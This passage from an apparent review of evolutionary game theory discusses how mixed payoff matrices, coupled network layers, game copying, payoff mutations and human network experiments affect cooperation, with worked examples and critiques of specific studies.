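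Neither test fully separates the two explanations, because any change in S from zero also changes which game a player is in. In *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, Amaral and colleagues drew one of two games at random for each interaction and varied how far apart the games were on the T–S plane. In a well-mixed population, the result always matched that of the average of the two games. On networks, it matched only when the games were close together. The further apart they were, the more the result differed from that of the average game, often in favour of cooperation.

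It also matters whose payoffs vary. In the model of Wang and colleagues, S affects only cooperators who meet defectors, so defectors earn the same with either matrix. The variation therefore makes some cooperators unusually successful, but no defectors. Wang and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity in general helps cooperation, but their results support that claim only for this kind of inequality.

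Mixing games can also reduce cooperation when the payoffs do not balance. In a study of how cooperation and the distribution of resources evolve together, Sun, de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues (2025) gave a share ω of players on a lattice a snowdrift game with S = +σ and the rest a prisoner's dilemma with S = −σ. The average S is then σ(2ω − 1), which is negative if fewer than half the players have the snowdrift game. When ω was low, cooperation disappeared for nearly every σ. At T = 1.05, it survived only if σ was very small, which makes the two games nearly the same. When snowdrift players were more common, a larger σ generally increased cooperation.

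Sun and colleagues added two rules to the model. The first raises the fitness of players who earn less than the average of their neighbours part or all of the way to that average. Under the second, all players start with one unit of resources, and a player who passes on its strategy takes 10 per cent of the other player's resources. Players pass on their strategies at a rate proportional to their resources.

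With half the players in each game and σ = 0.2, cooperation disappeared at about T = 1.225 without the transfer of resources and at about 1.325 with it. Raising low earners' fitness by 20 per cent of the gap to their neighbours increased cooperation but did not change either of these values of T. Raising it by the full gap increased cooperation much more, and cooperators were in the majority at T = 1.4 even with σ = 0, when everyone played the same game. Much of the cooperation in this study therefore comes from the added rules and would occur without any mixture of games.

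The resource rule also produced extreme inequality. In a run with T = 1.1, 73 per cent of the players ended up with less than 0.1 per cent of all resources, while the richest 19 per cent held 93 per cent. Almost everyone with more than five units cooperated, but so did 76 per cent of the poorest group. Snowdrift players were richer on average than players of the prisoner's dilemma. A guaranteed minimum reduced the inequality and increased cooperation among the richer players.

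### Pairwise and group games in competition

All the games in these models involve two players, but in *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, Szolnoki and Chen let pairwise games compete with group games on one lattice. Some players prefer to deal with each neighbour separately and play the weak prisoner's dilemma. Others prefer public goods games, but must play the prisoner's dilemma with any neighbour who prefers pairs, so a group can have two to five members. Players copy strategies and preferences independently, each with a probability given by the Fermi function.

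Players on a lattice take part in up to five public goods games, so those who prefer groups would earn more for that reason alone. Szolnoki and Chen therefore multiplied all public goods payoffs by 0.266, which made average incomes in the two games similar. Smaller payoffs have the same effect as more noise, so cooperators in a population that plays only the public goods game now need r to exceed 4.33 instead of 3.74.

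One would expect a higher r to help cooperation, but at T = 1.03 it did the opposite over part of the range:

| Factor r | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 3.57 | Only players who prefer pairs survive, some cooperating and some defecting |
| 3.57 to 3.92 | Both preferences and both strategies survive |
| Just above 3.92 | Everyone defects |
| High enough for the public goods game to sustain cooperation by itself | Only players who prefer groups survive, and cooperation returns |

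The population's average income fell as r, the return on the public good, rose through the second range. At low r, cooperators who prefer groups can coexist with cooperators who prefer pairs. As r rises, the group cooperators support one another better and displace the pair cooperators, whose presence had protected them from defectors who prefer groups. The group cooperators then cannot withstand these defectors alone, because r is still too low.

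In this model, a mixture of games can be worse than one of the games alone. For example, at r = 4 the population would be better off if nobody could choose the public goods game, because cooperators survive at T = 1.03 when everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma. The effect did not depend on the scaling factor. With unscaled payoffs and T = 1.02, all four types survived when r was between 2.16 and 2.28. The lattice does matter, because a third type nearby can change which of two types wins.

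### Groups of different sizes

Games with different numbers of players can also coexist without competing, when everyone takes part in both. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés and colleagues analysed public goods games for two and for three players side by side. The first contribution to a game is worth r, and each further one is worth w times the one before, with w₂ for pairs and w₃ for groups of three. If h is the share of games with three players and x the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population, the average advantage of cooperating is

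(1 − h)[(r/2)(1 + (w₂ − 1)x) − 1] + h[(r/3)(1 + (w₃ − 1)x)² − 1]

The first bracket is the gain from contributing in a pair, and the second is the gain in a group of three. If returns diminish in both games, the whole expression only falls as x increases, and if returns increase in both, it only rises. In either case, mixing the games shifts the thresholds for r but produces no new outcome. If returns diminish in one game and increase in the other, the expression can change direction, and a population may have two mixtures of cooperators and defectors at which both types earn the same.

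Suppose that r = 2.22, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 1.8. In a pair, the first contribution returns 1.11 to its contributor and the second 0.56, so players do best to contribute only if the other does not, as in a snowdrift game. In a group of three, the returns are 0.74, 1.33 and 2.40, so contributing pays only if someone else contributes too, as in a stag hunt. The formula gives these stable outcomes:

| Games played | Stable outcomes |
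|---|---|
| Pairs only | 20% cooperate |
| Groups of three only | Nobody cooperates, or everyone does if more than 20% cooperate at the start |
| Three quarters pairs, one quarter groups of three | 18% cooperate, or everyone does if more than 84% cooperate at the start |

Neither game alone has both a stable mixture and stable full cooperation. Adding the groups of three makes full cooperation possible, but a population that starts with few cooperators never reaches it and ends up with slightly fewer cooperators than in the pairwise game. Llabrés and colleagues identified this further region of bistability, which in this example covers only values of r between about 2.19 and 2.25.

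Zhu and colleagues also found that a mixture and full cooperation can both be stable even when all groups have five members, if returns increase in some groups and diminish in others. Llabrés and colleagues point out the similarity to work of this kind. In both models, some games reward a player for being among few contributors and others for being among many.

Llabrés and colleagues also simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, with an average of six pairwise games and two three-player games per player. When everyone had the same number of games, the results were close to those given by the formula for a well-mixed population. They attribute this to the pairwise comparison rule. On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation appeared at lower values of r. These hypergraphs also produced abrupt changes at w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 1.5, where a well-mixed population changes only gradually.

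When 5 per cent of the players cooperated at first, cooperation took over at a much lower r if those players had the most games than if they had the fewest. Cooperation was also easier to establish when the players with many pairwise games also had many three-player games. In both cases, well-connected players influence the result in pairwise and three-player games.

### Copying between linked networks

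People may have different contacts in each game, for example colleagues in one and neighbours in another. Modellers represent this with two linked networks, or layers. Either the same players appear in both networks, or each player in one has a counterpart in the other. Links that let players copy strategies across the networks have different effects from links that let payoffs in one network affect copying in the other.

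*Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of the first kind by Santos and colleagues. One network plays the prisoner's dilemma and the other the snowdrift game. Players usually imitate someone in their own network but sometimes imitate someone in the other. Imitation between the networks increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced it in the snowdrift game. One would expect this, because imitation carries each game's typical behaviour into the other, and cooperation is typically rarer in the prisoner's dilemma.

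In *Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar exchange between a prisoner's dilemma on a scale-free network and a public goods game on a lattice. Each network had 4,096 players, with T = 1.2 in the prisoner's dilemma and r = 2.5 in groups of five. Each player had a contact in the other network with probability p. Players with a contact ignored their own neighbours and copied the highest earner among the contact and the contact's neighbours.

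The model also included an incentive. Defectors gave up a share α of their income, and cooperators with below-average incomes divided the proceeds equally. With α = 0.25, the results were as follows:

| Chance p of a contact in the other network | Lattice (public goods game) | Scale-free network (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defectors take over | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.2 | Nearly everyone cooperates | Cooperation is lower but still high |
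| 0.8 | Defectors take over most of the lattice | Cooperation is low, and the hubs defect |

A few contacts with the scale-free network gave players on the lattice successful cooperators to copy, and clusters of cooperators could then spread. But contacts also brought defection to the scale-free network. Once its hubs defected, their neighbours copied them, and the lattice lost its source of cooperators. Overall cooperation was highest at p = 0.2, and incomes tended to be more equal where cooperation was higher. Jiang and colleagues conclude that moderate coupling promotes cooperation, but this holds only for the two networks combined. The scale-free network always did better by itself, and when the incentive was weaker, coupling left no cooperation in either network.

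Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) write in *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* that modellers usually rule out copying across layers, because allowing it would practically turn the layers into a single network with a complicated structure.

### Payoffs that count in another game

Liang and colleagues simulated the second kind of link. Their players take part in two games with the same neighbours on a lattice and can choose a different action in each. When a player considers copying a neighbour's action in the first game, it compares an effective payoff:

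(1 − θ) × payoff in the first game + θ × payoff in the second game

The weights are reversed for actions in the second game. When θ = 0, the games are separate, and when θ = 1, players copy actions in each game from those who do well in the other.

Cooperation increased with θ in pairs of prisoner's dilemmas and in pairs of public goods games. As θ approached 1, more than 80 per cent of players cooperated everywhere on the T–S plane, and the differences between the four types of game almost disappeared. Liang and colleagues report that the effect also held with combinations of different games, other updating rules and other networks, and was generally stronger with more than two games.

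A larger weight θ protects cooperators because the extra income from defecting counts for less when others decide whether to copy it. Suppose both games are weak prisoner's dilemmas with T = 1.1, and everyone cooperates except one player who defects in the first game. The defector earns 4.4 in that game and its neighbours earn 3 each, while everyone earns 4 in the second game. With K = 0.1, the probability that a neighbour copies the defection is almost 1 if θ = 0, 0.80 if θ = 0.9 and 0.5 if θ = 1.

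The same weight also makes players slower to copy successful cooperators. In their review of multilayer networks, Wang and colleagues argue that this hurts defectors more, because they rely on rapid invasion while cooperators have to build up clusters slowly. Liang and colleagues instead classify the encounters between players and conclude that several types of encounter together give cooperators a lasting advantage.

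This mechanism does not require the games to differ. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*, review a model by Jesús Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues in which people play the weak prisoner's dilemma on several random networks at once. They can act differently on each network, but others judge them by their total payoff. The more networks there were, the higher the temptation to defect (T) at which cooperators survived. Merging the networks into one would have had the opposite effect, because players would have had many more neighbours and the population would have been closer to well mixed.

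Total payoffs can also make differences between games irrelevant. Battiston and colleagues describe public goods games with a different r on each network. Games with a higher r could sustain cooperation even on a network where r was extremely low, but cooperation could survive on all the networks only if their average r was at least as high as the threshold for networks that all had the same r.

### Which results depend on the coupling rule

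The most consistent finding for linked networks is that cooperation increases when the income from defecting has less influence on whether others copy it. This happens when payoffs are added across networks or weighted between them, but also under a rule that does not link payoffs. In a model that the 2015 review describes, players are reluctant to give up a strategy that is common around their counterpart in the other network, and more willing to adopt one that is common there. The rule treats cooperation and defection alike, yet cooperators survived under conditions in which defectors would have taken over a single network.

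Coupling also tends to make cooperation levels more alike across games, which helps cooperation in a harsh game but can reduce it in a mild one. Cooperation fell in this way among the snowdrift players in the model of Santos and colleagues. Battiston and colleagues report a similar loss when others judge players by their total payoff over ten random networks. Cooperation increased in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, but defectors survived in many harmony games where everyone would have cooperated on a single network. A player who defects in one harmony game earns less there than it could, but it may do well on the other networks, and its neighbours then copy all its behaviour, including the defection.

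Other results depend on details of the rule or the network. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding up payoffs promoted cooperation even when the networks had no systematic overlap in their links. In the public goods game, it did so only if some pairs of players were linked on more than one network, and the benefit grew with the overlap. The best amount of coupling also varies. When Liang and colleagues increased the weight of the other game for all players, cooperation kept rising. But in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.05 described in the 2015 review, cooperation was highest when only some of the players had a link to the other network. Jiang and colleagues found an optimum of p = 0.2 under another rule, so these studies don't establish a general value for how closely two games should be linked.

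On scale-free networks, the choice of game can have almost no effect on the result. Kleineberg and Helbing simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game on several such networks at once, with players choosing whom to copy based on total payoffs. The results of the two games became more similar as the number of networks grew and as the same players were more often hubs on all of them. Hubs earned so much from their many games that others copied them whatever they did, and the result depended mainly on players' initial strategies.

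## Models in which the game spreads together with the strategy

In most of the mixed populations above, players copied each other's strategies but kept their own payoff matrices. In the models in this section, they copy the matrices too, so a matrix becomes more common if the players who use it earn a lot. A population that starts with every kind of game may then end up with only one or two.

### Matrices with the same total payoff

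When players can copy each other's payoff matrices, adding 1 to all four payoffs in one matrix makes a large difference, because its owner earns 1 more in every encounter whatever anyone does. The same addition makes no difference when everyone plays the same game. Sadekar and colleagues confirmed in simulations that if the four payoffs are completely random, the whole population ends up with the matrix that has the largest total.

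To remove this bias, they gave every matrix the same total. R and T always add up to 4, and S and P always add up to 2. Each player starts with a random T between 1 and 3 and a random S between 0 and 2, within limits that make the four games equally common. The condition ties the payoffs together, because a game with a low temptation must have a high reward:

| Game | R (both cooperate) | P (both defect) |
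|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Harmony | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Snowdrift | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

These ranges largely explain which games survive. If nearly everyone cooperates, players mostly earn R, so stag hunts and harmony games spread. If nearly everyone defects, they mostly earn P, so stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas spread. The snowdrift game does badly in both cases.

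### Copying games in a well-mixed population

The simulations had 2,500 players. In each step, a randomly chosen player compares its total payoff with that of another player. In the well-mixed version, each of the two meets four random opponents, and each pair plays two games, one with each player's matrix. The first player then tries to copy the other's game with probability p_g and the other's strategy with probability p_s, which was 1 in the main simulations. For example, if p_g is 0.1 and the Fermi function gives each attempt a 0.9 chance of success, the player copies only the strategy with probability 0.819, both with probability 0.081, and only the game with probability 0.009.

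When players could not copy games, about half the population ended up cooperating, regardless of how many cooperated at the start. Even with p_g = 0.01, the final share of cooperators depended strongly on the starting share. With p_g = 0.1, cooperation grew if more than half the players cooperated at the start and shrank if fewer did. The change at one half became more abrupt as p_g approached 1. The surviving games were mostly stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas when few players cooperated at the start, and mostly stag hunts and harmony games when many did.

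The threshold of one half follows from the chosen payoffs. The best matrix for a group of cooperators has R = 3 and S = T = P = 1. The best one for a group of defectors has R = T = P = 2 and S = 0. Suppose all cooperators have the first matrix, all defectors have the second, and a share x of the population cooperates. If each encounter counts the payoffs from both players' games, a cooperator earns 1 + 5x on average and a defector earns 4 − x. These are equal when x is one half. The threshold would generally be different if the payoffs had other totals or the mixture of games were uneven at the start.

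In Sadekar and colleagues' well-mixed population, half the players cooperated without game copying, although the paper describes it as a way for cooperation to survive. Game copying raised cooperation when cooperators started in the majority and lowered it when they started in the minority.

### Copying games on networks

A lattice helped cooperators much more. With p_g = 0.1, everyone ended up cooperating on lattices with very few rewired links, whatever the starting share of cooperators. When the researchers rewired more links at random, keeping each player's number of neighbours the same, cooperators could still grow from about 20 per cent or less of the population to a majority. Even a completely random network was clearly better for cooperators than a well-mixed population.

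With the two best matrices, a cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, and earns 19 over its eight games. The defector opposite earns 15. The cooperator earns more because matching a neighbour's cooperation gives a payoff of up to 3, while matching a neighbour's defection gives at most 2. A lattice therefore allows a group of cooperators with a good matrix to expand even when cooperators are rare in the population overall.

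Networks increased cooperation less when players considered copying the game at every opportunity (p_g = 1). The completely random network gave almost the same results as a well-mixed population. Partly rewired lattices still supported more cooperation, but less than with p_g = 0.1.

The initial positions of the games also mattered. One set of simulations used a 50-by-50 lattice with p_g = 1 and started with 20 per cent of the players cooperating. When the games started in random places, stag hunts and harmony games dominated at the end, though some prisoner's dilemmas remained. When players with the same type of game started next to each other, the prisoner's dilemmas disappeared, stag hunts became more common, and cooperation increased. The snowdrift game disappeared in both cases.

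On scale-free networks, a few cooperators were enough for cooperation to spread if they occupied the hubs. With p_g = 0.1, starting with three cooperators among the 2,500 players led to about 2,000 cooperators. With p_g = 1, starting with three led to fewer cooperators as connections were spread more evenly across the network. The three hubs had about 150 neighbours each on the most unequal networks and about 20 each on the most equal ones, while the average player had four.

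This result provides little evidence about cooperation itself. Payoffs in the model are never negative and players compare their totals, so hubs have an advantage whether they cooperate or defect. A cooperating hub surrounded by 150 defectors earns about 300, because S averages 1 and each pair plays two games, while a defector with four defecting neighbours earns about 8.

### Other sets of games

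*On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games* (Fort, 2007) varies only the temptation between players, with R = 1 and S = P = 0 for everyone. After each round on a square lattice, every player copies both the strategy and the temptation of the highest earner in its neighbourhood. In a typical run, 10,000 players started with 10,000 different temptations between 0 and 2, and only about 500 of those values survived.

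The average temptation rose from 1 to about 1.4. Temptation affects only the earnings of defectors, and defectors with a high temptation earn more, so more players imitate them. A low temptation does not bring cooperators a higher reward, whereas in the model of Sadekar and colleagues it does. Low temptations could still spread when a successful cooperator happened to have one, so all players who ended up with a temptation below 1 were cooperators.

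Fort found more cooperation in populations with mixed temptations than in a population where everyone had the same temptation, both with and without game copying. However, the comparison favours the mixed populations because, for instance, it compares temptations between 1 and 2 with a population in which everyone's temptation is 2. In this model, cooperation was generally lower when players copied others' temptations than when they kept their own.

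Fort then used random payoff matrices in *A minimal model for the evolution of cooperation through evolving heterogeneous games* (2008). Very few matrices survived, and when all the initial games were social dilemmas, the stag hunt prevailed. Some players always continued to cooperate. These results agree with those of Sadekar and colleagues, which is encouraging because the copying rules differ. A likely reason is that copying on a lattice produces groups of players who act alike, which favours matrices with high R among cooperators and high P among defectors.

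Copying can spread only games that are already in the population. If every matrix in a well-mixed population has T greater than R, a defector among cooperators always earns more than they do, so full cooperation cannot last, however often players copy games. Full cooperation can last only if the starting set includes some stag hunts or harmony games.

In *Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs*, Karev (2024) calculates the outcome when two games compete. Each player inherits a strategy and a probability β of using the second game's payoff matrix instead of the first's. A player's payoff is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs from the two games, and each player reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff against the whole population.

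In one example, the first game is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. The second game represents the first under death-birth updating on a network with three neighbours per player. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak had shown that the replicator equation can describe such a network if S and T are adjusted. Here S rises to 2 and T falls to 6, which makes the second game a snowdrift game but keeps the sum of the four payoffs at 14.

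Both games persist. Cooperators do best with the second matrix, because they get 2 from a defector instead of 0. Defectors do best with the first, because they get 8 from a cooperator instead of 6. In the long run, therefore, all cooperators use the second matrix and all defectors use the first. If a share y cooperates, cooperators earn 5y + 2(1 − y) and defectors earn 8y + (1 − y), which are equal when y is one quarter. If everyone had to use the second matrix, half the population would cooperate.

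Karev reports that players who mix the games persist in this comparison but die out in a later one with identical payoffs. The equations support the second result. The example is also hard to interpret because the second matrix describes what happens on a network, and a player in a well-mixed population cannot inherit a network.

### Temptation that depends on success

A player's payoffs can also change without the player copying anyone. In the model that Szolnoki and Perc illustrated with rich and poor passengers, everyone plays the weak prisoner's dilemma. A player's temptation payoff is 1.01 in the next round if its last total payoff was above a threshold, and the usual, higher value T otherwise. On a square lattice, lowering the threshold let cooperators survive at higher values of T.

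To find out why, the researchers started with cooperators and defectors in alternating stripes, with T = 1.3. At first the cooperators advanced at every threshold, because straight borders favour them. As random copying made the borders ragged, some defectors gained more cooperating neighbours. With a threshold of 3 or 4, the defectors then advanced and eventually took over, but with a low enough threshold the cooperators kept advancing.

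Where the boundary between cooperators and defectors is ragged, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector may each have two cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 2.6, so with K = 0.1 the cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.998. If the threshold is 2, the defector's temptation drops after one such round. The defector then earns 2.02, and the probability falls to 0.55. Since 2.02 is still above the threshold, the temptation stays low while the defector has two cooperators to exploit. The rule therefore weakens defectors where they would otherwise spread. With a threshold of 3, this defector would keep the higher temptation.

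On scale-free networks, hubs earn so much that they are above almost any threshold, so the threshold's effect depended mainly on players with a moderate number of neighbours. Defectors among these players can stop cooperation from spreading from the hubs to the many players with few neighbours, and a low threshold weakens these defectors. Szolnoki and Perc also reversed the rule, giving successful players the high temptation and unsuccessful ones a temptation of 1.01. Cooperation still increased by a similar amount.

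They conclude that the details matter less than letting players perceive the situation differently. But under both rules, some players have a lower temptation than in the ordinary game and nobody has a higher one, so part of the benefit may come from making the dilemma milder. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their fixed multigames by keeping the average payoff matrix the same. Perc and Szolnoki had themselves warned in 2009 that a major difficulty in designing coevolutionary rules is to avoid promoting cooperation directly.

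### What copying a game could mean

A payoff matrix lists consequences, and people cannot always copy the consequences that someone else faces. Technology is the clearest case in which they can. A farmer can adopt a neighbour's crop without adopting the neighbour's habits, as the separate copying probabilities allow. But there is no reason to expect different crops to have the same total payoff. A crop that is more productive whatever people do should spread for that reason, an outcome Sadekar and colleagues deliberately excluded by fixing the total. Fixing it helps isolate the effect of the game's structure, but does not realistically describe competing technologies.

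If the matrix represents a person's perception, imitation is difficult because others have to see the payoff first. Someone may care little about getting a free ride on a bus, but this is not visible in their income. Copying could still work if people infer satisfaction from behaviour, or if attitudes spread along with visible success.

Institutions fit the model less well, because rules usually apply to everyone in an interaction. For example, one person cannot adopt another village's irrigation rules on their own. The model would make more sense if each player represented a whole village, but then one would also need to explain how the village chooses its strategy.

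Fort distinguishes between a payoff matrix that belongs to a place and one that belongs to an organism. A player cannot copy the quality of a neighbour's pasture, so models of game transitions suit the first case better. But organisms can inherit traits that affect their payoffs. Yeast, for example, produces an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into simpler sugars, some of which leak out and feed other cells. According to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, the fitness a cell loses by making the enzyme and the share of the sugars it captures determine whether producers die out (the prisoner's dilemma), coexist with non-producers (the snowdrift game) or take over (a game in which producing is always better).

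### Payoffs that change by mutation

Mutations that alter payoffs can introduce new games into a population. Akçay and Roughgarden (2011), in *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, asked whether a population playing the prisoner's dilemma can resist such mutations. They found that mutants can invade if they give their partners an incentive to cooperate. The resulting game resembles the hawk–dove game, which has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game. For a large class of mutations, several payoff matrices then coexist permanently.

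A physical characteristic can change the game in a similar way. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, modelled two predators that either chase a herd openly or stalk it. Chasing is riskier but makes it easier for the partner to catch something. In their example, prey size increases with the cube of the predator's size, while appetite increases only in proportion to it. Between sizes of 0.58 and 1, hunting is a prisoner's dilemma in which both predators stalk, although both would do better if they chased. Selection favours larger predators, and above size 1 their prey is big enough to leave something for an unsuccessful partner, which turns hunting into a hawk–dove game. Above size 1.41, one carcass feeds both predators, and everyone chases.

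The last step depends on the exact numbers. For predators above size 1.41, stalking and chasing have exactly equal payoffs when the partner chases. If a stalker with a chasing partner succeeded 43 per cent of the time instead of 42.5, some stalking would persist at every size. Király and colleagues present the example as an illustration and note that their model does not always end in a harmony game.

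Evolving payoffs can also destroy cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 players in a repeated donation game. A strategy gave the probability of cooperating after each combination of the two players' last actions. Cooperation cost 1 and gave a benefit of 3 at first, and it became common while only strategies could change. The researchers then allowed mutations that raised or lowered a player's benefit and cost together, according to

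b = 1.25c + 1.75

Most of the population now switched to defection. While players cooperate, a mutant with a higher benefit and cost earns more, because b − c increases with c. But b/c falls, which makes cooperation easier to exploit. The last two columns apply Stewart and Plotkin's formulas to strategies that always cooperate with a copy of themselves and to strategies that always defect against one. They give the share of each type that no other strategy can invade:

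| Cost c | Benefit b | b − c | b/c | Cooperative strategies that resist invasion | Defecting strategies that resist invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 4 | 6.75 | 2.75 | 1.69 | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

The average payoff often fell even as the potential payoff from mutual cooperation rose. The collapse also occurred under weak selection and when mutations to payoffs were rarer than mutations to strategies.

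Whether cooperation collapses depends on how benefit and cost are related. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It even became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, although the reward for cooperating then declined. Stewart and Plotkin suggest that marine bacteria face the kind of trade-off that leads to collapse. These bacteria release molecules that collect iron for the whole group, and a mutation that improves a cell's uptake of the iron can increase both its benefit and its metabolic cost.

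In another version, mutations could let a cooperator with a defecting partner recover a share α of the lost benefit, so that S = αb − c. Cooperation again collapsed at first. Then α rose to its maximum of 1, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, and most players came to alternate between cooperating and defecting. When two such players take turns, each earns b − c/2 per round on average, which is more than the b − c each would earn if both always cooperated.

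## Experiments with people on networks

The models described so far depend on an updating rule that the modellers chose. Experiments with people can test the models' predictions and show how people actually change their behaviour. In a typical experiment, participants use computers to play the same game for many rounds with neighbours whose identity they do not know. After each round they see what their neighbours did and, in some experiments, earned. Participants usually choose one action for all their neighbours, and the experimenters pay them according to their payoffs.

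Some experiments compare networks of different shapes. Others compare a fixed network with a shuffled one, in which players change places before every round. Shuffled players keep the same number of neighbours but meet different people. A fixed network may help cooperation even if its shape does not matter.

### Two games on the same networks

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, ran a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, each on three kinds of network: a ring on which players had two neighbours on either side, a small-world network (a ring with a few rewired links), and a random network. Each network had 18 players with four neighbours on average, and the groups played for about 80 rounds. In the stag hunt, most groups started with many players hunting stag and ended with everyone doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was hard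 to reach on all three networks.

The participants therefore treated the two games very differently, as the models predict. But the theory of rare mistakes predicts hare hunting in the long run, because hare hunting was risk-dominant with Cassar's payoffs. Hunting stag was the better choice only if more than two thirds of a player's neighbours did so.

Cassar also reported that stag hunting was most common, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma least common, on the small-world network. These differences are much less certain. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, point out that in the prisoner's dilemma the networks differed about as much in the first 20 rounds as overall. A group that starts with more cooperation tends to keep it, so 80 rounds played by one group are not 80 independent observations. Only about three groups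 played each game on each kind of network, and the apparent effect of network shape disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between sessions. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, raise a similar doubt about the stag hunt.

### When a fixed network helps in the prisoner's dilemma

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 secondary-school students in Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours varied widely, from 2 to 16. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing if the neighbour defected. After 51 rounds on these fixed networks,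 the same students played 59 rounds on shuffled ones.

On both fixed networks, about 60 per cent of the students cooperated at first. The share soon fell to about 40 per cent and then more slowly to about 30. The decline was almost identical on the two networks, although earlier simulations had suggested that unequal networks are especially good for cooperators. However, the experiment did not reproduce the advantage that hubs have in those simulations. Students saw their neighbours' payoffs divided by the number of neighbours, and in simulations the same division removes most of the increase in cooperation on unequal networks.

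The result on the lattice is also less surprising than Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest. Their payoffs correspond to a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43. Szabó and Fáth report simulations with pairwise comparison in which, at a typical noise level, cooperators on a square lattice die out when T is above about 1.07.

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found that a fixed network can help people cooperate if the benefit of cooperation is large enough. Participants played on rings. Cooperating cost c = 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings but declined on rings where players were shuffled.

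In the second experiment, 1,163 people played online for 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Each person had 2, 4 or 6 neighbours, and b/c was also 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised when b/c was above the number of neighbours and kept declining otherwise. This is the same condition as the one calculated for death-birth updating. Cooperators formed clusters only when the condition held, and defectors then no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Shuffling made cooperation decline even when the condition held.

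Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit because their payoffs did not meet this condition. For prisoner's dilemmas that are not donation games, they replace b/c with (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S). Besides the studies above, they examined experiments by Traulsen and colleagues, by Grujić and colleagues, and by Kirchkamp and Nagel:

| Experiment | b/c or its equivalent | Neighbours | Condition met |
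|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 3.3 | 5 | No |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 on average | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | With 4 neighbours |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 5.67 | 4, or 3.13 on average | Yes |

Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants the payoffs of the game, so people had to work them out by trying different actions. This may have broken up clusters of cooperators.

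The condition alone cannot explain why Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' result differs from the later one, because their payoffs met it. But the two studies mainly tested different things. Rand and colleagues compared fixed networks with shuffled ones, using different people for each, whereas Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues mainly compared two fixed networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also ran shuffled rounds, but only after the fixed ones, when many students had already begun to defect, so comparing those rounds cannot separate the effect of shuffling from that of experience. Both results can hold if keeping the same neighbours helps cooperation but the shape of the network hardly matters.

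Cooperation is also harder to sustain when people change their action without any example to follow. When b/c was above the number of neighbours, Rand and colleagues' participants switched from cooperation to defection 5.1 per cent of the time even if all their neighbours had cooperated. Switching at this rate raises the b/c threshold for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. More frequent switching would raise it further, so a ratio of 5.67 may not have been enough for the Spanish students. Rand and colleagues speculate that students of that age experiment more. Each network also had only one group of students, so chance could have affected the result.

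The evidence for the exact threshold is also limited. Only three of Rand and colleagues' nine combinations had b/c above the number of neighbours, and in two of these, players had just two neighbours. The third had four neighbours and b/c = 6, only slightly above the exact death-birth threshold of 5.5 for a group of 24.

### Public goods and seeded contributors

Suri and Watts recruited people online to play a public goods game in groups of 24, where each person had five neighbours. The five networks they used ranged from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was everyone else's neighbour, to a random network with few triangles. In each of ten rounds, participants received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 points to each neighbour.

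Unlike in the lattice models, all of the benefit stays in the neighbourhood, so the game is equivalent to a donation game. A contributor loses 0.6 and gives away 2 points in total, which makes b/c about 3.3. (Rand and colleagues give 2.67, but both values are below 5.)

Contributions declined similarly on all five networks, and the differences were not significant in any round. With only three to eight groups per network, the experiment could have missed small effects. The b/c rule also predicts that cooperation fails at this ratio, so the experiment does not show how network shape would affect contributions if contributing were more valuable.

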